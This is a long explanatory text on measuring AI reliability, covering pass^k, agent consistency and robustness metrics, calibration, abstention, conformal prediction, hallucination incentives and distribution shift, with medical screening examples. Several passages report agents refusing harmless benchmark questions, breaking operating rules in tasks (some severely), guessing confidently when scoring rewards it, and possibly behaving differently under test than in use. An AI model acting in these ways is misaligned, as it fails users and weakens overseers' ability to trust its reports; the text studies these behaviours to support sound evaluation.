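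The aviation target is a tolerated rate of severe harm caused by the machine. A failed flight control system can bring down an aircraft that would otherwise have landed safely, whereas the people whose melanomas System B misses were already ill. Such a rate therefore suits aircraft better than it suits System B, which can do a great deal of good while missing one melanoma in ten.

Nobody can demonstrate the aviation target by testing alone. By the rule of 3/n, demonstrating it would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take some 300,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate. Engineers therefore also analyse how a system can fail. Rabanser and colleagues mention that US nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failure modes. If two components fail independently,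 each in one hour out of 100,000, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

This multiplication is hard to justify for AI. Two models that learned from similar photographs will probably miss some of the same melanomas, and nobody can list a neural network's possible failures as completely as a valve's. A maker can get part of the benefit by adding simple rules that are easy to test. For example, the screening service could send everyone with a bleeding mole to a dermatologist, whatever System B's output.

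## Testing whether the system succeeds every time

System B's recall of 90% is an average that could arise in different ways. The program may miss the same 2 melanomas in 20 however often a nurse photographs them, or it may have a 10% chance of missing any melanoma on any photograph, depending on the light and the angle. If the misses depend on light and angle, the nurse can take two photographs and refer the patient when the program flags either one. This raises recall to 99% but nearly doubles the number of false alarms. If the program always misses the same melanomas, a second photograph does not improve recall.

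A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so succeeding once doesn't guarantee that it will succeed again. This variation is a nuisance when estimating an average, but it matters in itself to someone who has to depend on each answer.

### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose two customer service agents each complete 90% of their tasks. The first always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and fails the other ten. The second has a 90% chance of completing any task on any attempt. After one run through the 100 tasks, mean accuracy is about 90% for both, but running every task several times would show that only the second agent's results vary between attempts.

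Evaluators use two metrics for this. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k runs succeed is pass^k. For a task with a success probability of p on each independent run:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Averaging over all tasks gives the agent's score. With four runs per task, the two agents look like this:

| | Mean accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
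|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic agent | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

Any agent with a mean accuracy of 90% has a pass^4 between 65.6% and 90%, and the more its failures fall on the same tasks, the higher its pass^4.

Nobody knows p, so the evaluator runs each task n times, counts c successes, and works out the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, are all successes:

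pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With five successes in six runs, pass^4 is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%. That shortcut is too high on average, because an extra success by chance raises the fourth power more than an extra failure lowers it.

The choice between the two metrics depends on who checks the output. A programmer who can run four proposed repairs through automatic tests needs only one that works, so pass@4 is the relevant figure. For an agent that issues refunds with nobody watching, pass^k is more relevant.

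Both agents fail the same number of customers, so the steady one isn't necessarily better. Its failures are easier to find, and a developer can then fix them or send those tasks to a person. Until someone does, though, it fails the same people every time, just as a program that always missed melanomas on dark skin would keep failing patients with dark skin. The erratic agent's failures are harder to predict but easier to correct by majority vote. Running it three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, provided that its answers are simple enough to compare and that it doesn't act on them before the vote.

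### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies both metrics to questions that most people can answer. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November 2026. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families of four, each with a "seed" prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. In one prompt, the system is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

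The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without tools. Their strictest metric, family pass^4, requires four correct answers out of four on each of the four prompts, or sixteen in all. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single runs right but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. Results for four of the 18 models show how differently a family score can arise:

| Model | Single run | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
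|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the steady agent, despite its drop from 97.8% to 92.4%. Its first three figures are almost equal, so it nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given prompt. If its errors were random, it would have only a 70% chance of sixteen correct answers in a row. Its score drops mostly because any of the four prompts in a family may be one of the few that it always fails. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic, with a 31-point gap between pass@4 and pass^4. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

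Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a family counts as solved if any of its sixteen answers is right, even if the model always fails three of its four prompts. Even the top five models had a 2% to 3% chance of failing all four attempts at an individual prompt.

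The distribution of failures is better evidence for their conclusion. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three on every run. The models apparently have the skill but fail on a particular picture or wording, often the same one across models. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

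About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many were near misses, such as a count off by one. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that the researchers had changed. Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors by cause, and Gemini 4 Carbon, as a second judge, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Both are among the tested models, and people only spot-checked the labels, so the shares are approximate.

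Reasoning more before answering helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more on text tasks than on vision tasks. When the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

These rates don't describe ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They filtered the variants in a similar way with seven models. If only one easy question in fifty passed these filters, a model that fails 4% of the benchmark might fail fewer than one easy question in a thousand. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the filters did not target them directly, but they may still favour questions that expose weaknesses shared by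 successive models.

People also make mistakes on the "easy" seed prompts. Four people tried each one with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers kept the seeds that at least three of them solved. People answered those seeds correctly 90.8% of the time, a lower rate than the top models achieved on the whole benchmark. The researchers didn't ask them to repeat a question or try the variants, so there is no human family pass^4 for comparison. If their errors were independent and the variants equally hard, one person trying each of the four prompts in a family once would get all four right only about 68% of the time.

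### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent that books flights can vary in more ways than a model that answers one question. It can take a different route to the same result, spend fifty times as much computing power on the way, or break a rule while completing the task. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose twelve metrics in four dimensions, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The three predictability metrics concern the agent's stated confidence. The other nine are:

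| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | average over tasks of (2 × share of successful runs − 1)² |
| Consistency of action types | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency of action order | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's / length of the longer sequence |
| Resource consistency | e^(−average of standard deviation / mean) for cost, time and so on |
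| Robustness to faults, to changed formats and to rewording (three metrics) | accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Compliance | share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the worst breach, over the tasks with a breach |

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, without its faulty tasks. Every agent attempted each task five times.

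Where they could, the researchers set the "temperature" to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable next word. Outputs still vary somewhat, for instance because a server rounds numbers slightly differently when it handles many requests at once. The researchers acknowledge that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. Reasoning models don't offer the setting, so they ran with their makers' defaults, which makes comparisons between the two kinds of model a little uneven.

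#### Consistency

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that an agent passes on all five runs, 0.36 if it passes four times and 0.04 if it passes three times. It is also 1 for a task that the agent fails every time, because the metric is meant to be independent of the agent's capability. Over many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. Using only five runs tends to inflate the score somewhat. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average.

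The two metrics for actions differ in whether order counts. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, asks the customer to confirm and issues a refund. On the next run, it takes the same actions but asks the customer before looking up the booking. Both runs contain the same types of action, so the score that ignores order is 1. Turning one sequence of three actions into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A company that audits its agents may care about the order even if the customer gets the same refund.

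Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. The team's results site, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, and their use of computing power was hard to predict, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their approach varies more.

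#### Robustness to faults and rewording

To test robustness to faults, the researchers gave tools a 20% chance of failing, for example with a time-out or a rejected login. To test changed formats, they altered details such as field names and the way the tools returned data. To test rewording, they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% under such a change has a robustness of 0.9.

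Most models scored close to the maximum on faults and formats, but they differed widely on rewording. An agent can cope with a broken tool yet fail when a user says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This may be because a broken tool returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, but the agent gets no warning when it misreads an instruction.

The ratio can also hide changes. If a paraphrase makes an agent fail ten tasks that it used to pass and pass ten that it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same and its robustness is 1. Comparing results task by task, as with two systems on the same melanomas, would reveal these changes.

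#### Severity of failures

The safety metrics use the rule breaches that, as described earlier, a language model found in the agents' records. It rated each breach as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4 tasks out of 100, and three of the breaches are low and one is high. Compliance is 0.96, and the average severity is (3 × 0.25 + 1) / 4, or 0.44, so the harm severity score is 0.56. The overall safety score combines the two:

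safety = 1 − share of tasks with a breach × average severity = 1 − 0.04 × 0.44 = 0.98

If the developer now eliminates the three minor breaches, the harm severity score falls from 0.56 to 0 even though the agent is clearly safer, because the only breach left is severe. Readers should therefore always check the score alongside the compliance figure. The weights are also a value judgement, like deciding how many false alarms equal one missed melanoma. They make four minor breaches as bad as one severe breach, but an airline might well think exposing one customer's data is worse than a hundred skipped confirmations.

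The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, and most breaches were low or moderate in severity. Severe breaches were rare but still occurred. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's verdicts have their own reliability problems, and they plan to check their safety metrics against human judgement.

### Whether reliability has lagged behind accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and one of the confidence metrics. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while this score improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very slight on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that better performance on tasks may not be enough to make agents dependable.

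Part of this result follows from the design of the metrics. Suppose an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 20% to 80%. Its outcome consistency stays at 0.36, because its results are as unpredictable at 80% as at 20%. But its pass^4 rises from 0.2% to 41%, so a company that needs four successes in a row has a far better agent. Two of the three robustness metrics were also near their maximum for most models, which left little room for improvement. The study is good evidence that agents have not become much more repeatable, but people who use the newer agents may still run into failures much less often than before.

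The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest. GPT-6.2 Astra's near-identical scores on Humanity's First Exam suggest that the best current models can be very consistent on short questions, though in long tasks with tools there are many more points at which runs can diverge.

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in quite different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a separate measurement would be unnecessary for a perfectly accurate model, since a model that is always right is always consistent. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as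 models improve.

Whether mean accuracy is enough to judge a system's consistency depends on how often people use the system. At a mean accuracy of 90%, pass^4 can be anywhere from 65.6% to 90%. At 99.9%, it must be between 99.6% and 99.9%, so accuracy is a good enough measure for anyone who needs four successes. For someone who needs a thousand, the range at 99.9% accuracy is 37% to 99.9%, and agents that serve the public will often need that many. Accuracy below 100% also doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are, so severity needs its own test in any case.

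Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and let evaluators drop or reweight the metrics that don't suit the application.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They would count a system as succeeding if it detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person, and as failing if it reaches a correct answer through unsound reasoning. Pass^k misses this second kind of failure when the grader sees only final answers.

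Humanity's First Exam treats every refusal as a failure, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of runs. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%. Treating refusals as failures seems fair in this test because the questions were harmless, but a refusal could be the right response to a question about medication.

### Answers that change from day to day

Pan and colleagues add that evidence of reliability holds only while conditions stay materially the same, so a system should be tested again after a change to its model, instructions or tools. Chatbot users have no control over these changes, which the company can make suddenly.

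Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots by asking them the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers the first ten weeks. Staff scored repeated answers by hand for 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, which requires a chatbot to give materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. The others were factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility.

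The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably. The charity Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. It also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and stating rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In an earlier trial on fake images and false claims circulating online, Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

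Twenty-two questions are too few to give a precise failure rate, and they are not a random sample of what people ask, because the charity chose them for their public importance. The daily repetition is more useful, because a single test could miss an intermittent fault. A chatbot with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each day would be wrong on about seven days out of seventy, and would have less than one chance in a thousand of being right on all seventy.

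An answer may change because of chance, a new version of the model, a different web page in the search results or a real change in the facts. An evaluator can separate chance from the other causes by asking the question several times on the same day. If the answers vary as much within a day as they do between days, chance alone could explain the changes.

A system should change its answer when the correct answer changes. If a government raises a benefit, a chatbot that keeps giving the old amount is consistent but wrong. The evaluator therefore has to update the reference answers as the facts change, and mark a different answer as inconsistent only if the correct one has stayed the same.

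## Testing whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy

System B's average recall is of limited use to a nurse deciding what to do about one patient's mole, because the program may do better than average on sharp photographs of ordinary moles and much worse on blurred ones. Many systems therefore attach a confidence figure to each output, such as "harmless, 88%". If the figures are accurate, the nurse can leave the high-confidence cases to the program and ask a dermatologist about the rest. Evaluators can check the figures against the ground truth, as they do the outputs.

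### How a system produces a confidence figure

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in a class = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^score over all classes

If a mole gets a score of 2 for "harmless" and 0 for "melanoma", the program's confidence that it is harmless is e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. The formula does not guarantee that the program will be right about 88% of such moles.

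A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. These probabilities don't directly give the chance that an answer is right, because the model could word the same answer in many ways. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compares three ways to estimate that chance. The simplest is to ask the model, after it has answered, how likely its answer is to be correct. For P(True), the evaluator shows the model the answer in a new conversation, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability the model assigns to the "correct" option. For P(IK), short for "I know", the evaluator asks the model, before it answers, whether it knows the answer. Moon does not treat P(True) or P(IK) as real probabilities until they have been adjusted on questions with known answers.

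Evaluators can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This method misses errors that a model repeats every time, like those of the steady agent.

### Calibration error, discrimination and the Brier score

A calibrated system is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence, on 60% of those to which it gives 60%, and so on. To measure how far a system departs from this, evaluators group answers with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

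calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a chatbot gives 90% confidence for 100 answers, of which 75 are right, and 60% confidence for another 100, of which 60 are right:

calibration error = 100/200 × |75% − 90%| + 100/200 × |60% − 60%| = 7.5 percentage points

This average understates the problem for anyone who relies on the answers given with 90% confidence, which are wrong 25% of the time instead of the expected 10%.

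The measured calibration error also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and 75 in each set are right. If the two sets are measured separately, each is off by 15 points. If they are combined, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the calibration error is zero. Small groups can exaggerate the error. With ten answers per group at 80% confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 10 points, even for a perfectly calibrated system.

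Suppose a system gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, which evaluators measure with AUROC. Here they compare the confidence given to right and wrong answers, rather than the scores given to melanomas and harmless moles. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random confidence figures. The chatbot with the 7.5-point calibration error does slightly better, at 0.59.

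The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the system gives a confidence of c, the expected score is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Statisticians call a measure a proper scoring rule if a system can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its probability of being correct. Calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, since a system can bring it to zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence.

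Three systems that are each right on 80 of 100 answers show how the measures differ:

| System | Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| F | 95% for 80 answers (76 right), 20% for the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| G | 40% for every right answer, 30% for every wrong one | 54 points | 1.00 | 0.31 |

System G has the worst Brier score, but its confidence scores are easy to repair. Once an evaluator has found the pattern on labelled cases, the developer can replace 40% with a figure near 100% and 30% with one near zero. This kind of replacement doesn't help with System E, because it gives the same confidence score to all its answers, right or wrong.

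### Confidence in recent AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks, τ-bench (customer service) and GAIA (web browsing and file handling). Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On its *Key Findings* page, the team therefore recommends measuring the two properties separately.

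The team's results site has a page for each model, including *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last column below adds a baseline, the Brier score the agent would have had if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence on every task.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Baseline |
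|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 67 points | 0.41 | 0.620 | 0.163 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 27 points | 0.57 | 0.305 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 11 points | 0.72 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The improvement is large, but even GPT-5.5 only just beats the baseline. With 26 tasks, all of these figures are rough.

According to the site's *Benchmark* page, the most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA solved 79.2% of the tasks, with a calibration error of 21 points and an AUROC of 0.57. An agent that gave 100% confidence on every task would have had the same calibration error at that accuracy. Some of the progress in calibration may therefore come from agents that are always highly confident and now succeed more often. This can't explain all the progress, because another agent solved 68.5% of the tasks with a calibration error of only 3 points and an AUROC of 0.80.

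### Abstention

A system with useful confidence figures can abstain, which means that it withholds an answer below some threshold and passes the case to a person. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but lowers coverage, the share of cases that the system answers. Suppose a clinic tests a chatbot on 1,000 patients' questions:

| Answers only if confidence is at least | Coverage | Right answers | Accuracy on the cases answered |
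|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 388 of 400 | 97.0% |
| 80% | 70% | 652 of 700 | 93.1% |
| 60% | 90% | 792 of 900 | 88.0% |
| 0% | 100% | 832 of 1,000 | 83.2% |

A clinic that wants at least 93% of the chatbot's answers to be right can set the threshold at 80% and have its staff answer the other 300 questions. If the staff have time for only 100, the clinic has to accept 88% accuracy or not use the chatbot.

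Accuracy on the cases answered is an average too. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% adds 300 answers, of which 264 (88%) are right. A clinic that considers 88% too low for any patient should keep the threshold at 95%, even though combined accuracy of 93.1% looks acceptable. It should also check coverage for each group of patients, because a mole program could reach high accuracy by abstaining on most photographs of dark skin. And it should confirm the chosen threshold on new cases, because the threshold that performs best on a test set does so partly by chance.

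System E's curve is flat. All of its answers have the same confidence, so it can only answer every question or none.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a program assigns probabilities to several skin conditions, and the clinic wants the set to include the true condition at least 90% of the time. It could proceed as follows:

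1. Run the program on 99 photographs with known diagnoses that the developers did not use in training.
2. For each photograph, subtract the probability that the program gave to the true condition from 1. A high result means that the program did badly.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, say 0.85. With n photographs and a tolerated error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
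4. For each new photograph, include every condition to which the program gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

If the program gives a harmless mole a probability of 97%, the set contains only that diagnosis. If it gives melanoma 50%, a harmless mole 30% and a wart 16%, the set contains all three, and a doctor should look at the patient.

If the new photograph is like the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are poor, though the sets will then be larger and less useful.

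The argument relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the 100 photographs are equally likely to arrive in any order. A new camera or a different group of patients breaks that assumption. Data that arrive in a stream can also break it, as Pan and colleagues note, because successive cases may depend on each other.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. In the screening programme, a set that always contained just "harmless" would meet it but, like System A, miss every melanoma. The clinic can extend the guarantee to melanomas by computing a separate cut-off from melanoma photographs alone, if it has enough of them.

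### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

Abstention helps users, but most benchmarks give no credit for it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason language models keep producing confident falsehoods. Under the usual scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a chance p of being right can expect p points from answering and none from abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing. Developers tune and select models partly by these scores, which favours models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but might still rate a reply with factual errors higher than "I don't know".

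OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points:

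expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being correct is higher than the confidence threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51, which reverses their ranking by accuracy. A model that never answered would score 0, higher than both.

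Exams such as the American SAT used to penalise wrong answers in a similar way. Unlike earlier hallucination tests, the proposal tells the model the penalty and changes the main benchmarks instead of adding another specialised one. How much harm an error does depends on the use, so an unstated penalty would reward whichever model happened to suit the penalty the evaluator chose.

The published version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests the idea on four leading models of the time. The researchers added a safeguard that makes a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but also reduced its errors. With a stated penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46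 to 0.55.

An unstated penalty of 1 also favoured the safeguard, with a rise from 0.43 to 0.52, so the penalty itself seems to matter more here than stating it. Stating the rule matters more when wrong guesses aren't penalised, because a cautious model that knows this can guess too. When the researchers told both small models from the SimpleQA example to answer everything, the GPT-5 model scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini lost its lead.

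Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that their scoring does not allow for hedged answers such as "I would guess". They also warn against using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that gives only false answers has a calibration error of zero if it assigns each one 0% confidence.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a penalty gives a model an incentive to abstain but not an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. The four models in the test by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

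Moon tested three training stages of each of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should, if anything, increase it. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is applying the threshold. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when Moon supplied the probability that their answer was correct.

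These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading ones. Other tests also found weak responses to penalties. According to Moon, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that abstention rates barely changed as the penalty grew, and *I-CALM* (2026) found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train a single model to follow any stated threshold, which earlier attempts had failed to do.

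A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model and withhold every answer whose adjusted P(True) is below it. At a threshold of 50%, this method answered 46% of Moon's questions with 71% accuracy. With the "I abstain" instruction, accuracy was 82%, but only 7% of the questions were answered and the overall score was lower. However, the adjustment needs labelled questions that resemble the real ones. When Moon adjusted P(True) on one set of factual questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the models scored worse at a threshold of 75% than they would have by abstaining every time.

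## Checking whether test performance carries over to real use

Moon's adjusted confidence figures stopped working when the questions came from a different set. Any score can become misleading in the same way. System B's recall of 90% was measured on the photographs in the test set, but the health service will give the program new photographs, and nurses, dermatologists and patients will then decide what to do with its output. If the system is a language model, it may also behave differently in a test than in real use.

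### When the cases change

Researchers call a difference between the test cases and the cases in use distribution shift. Suppose System B finds 95% of melanomas on sharp photographs and 70% on blurred ones, and 80% of the test photographs are sharp:

recall in the test = 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

If only 40% of the nurses' photographs are sharp, recall falls to 80%, though the program is the same. An evaluator who measured recall separately on sharp and blurred photographs can predict this drop by weighting the two results by the new shares of each type. This doesn't work if the clinics buy a phone whose software smooths out the ragged edges the program relies on, because recall on sharp photographs is then no longer 95%.

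A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a well-known example. Epic Systems, a US company that makes hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

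Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons for the gap. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected that suspicion. Another reason is that outcome labels in some comparisons did not follow clinical criteria.

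Epic released a second version in 2022. Unlike the first, it combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

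The four sites still differed considerably:

| Health system | AUROC | Cut-off that gives 60% recall | Precision at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins outside the hospital. The Michigan and Oregon sites are specialist centres with more complex patients, whose sepsis more often starts during their stay.

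Even the 60% recall excludes some sepsis patients. The new version needs a blood count to score a patient reliably in the first hour, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour but had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower recall there from 60% to about 42%.

The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts each patient once or every prediction separately. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 672 in a week, and evaluators usually take each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did this for 31,951 hospital stays and got an AUROC of 0.86. When they counted every prediction separately, the AUROC was 0.62, and precision fell from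 14.5% to 4%. The per-patient figure is useful for deciding whom to put on a watchlist, but a nurse responding to a single alert needs the per-prediction figure.

### Monitoring a system after release

A hospital can run a new system silently before using it in care. The system scores real patients without showing clinicians the results, and an evaluator later compares the scores with what happened. This catches existing differences between the test data and real use, but detecting later changes, which engineers call drift, requires continued monitoring.

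The quickest method is to monitor the system's inputs and outputs, which requires no diagnoses. Suppose the health service screens 10,000 people a month. System B should flag about 5.2% of them, and with only random variation, the monthly figure will almost always fall between 4.5% and 5.8%. A month at 8% would be a reason to check whether a new phone is in use or the software has a fault.

However, the flag rate barely reflects missed melanomas, because melanoma is so rare. If System B's recall halved from 90% to 45%, it would flag only nine fewer people a month, and the flag rate would fall from 5.18% to 5.09%.

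To notice that, the service has to find out which of the people it cleared later turned out to have melanoma, for example from a cancer registry. It should expect two such cases per month of screening at 90% recall and four at 80%. But even at 90% recall, about one month in seven would have four or more by chance. The difference is clear over a full year, with about 48 cases instead of 24, but by then many of those patients have gone a long time without treatment. The service should therefore also have dermatologists regularly recheck a batch of known melanomas photographed with the current phones.

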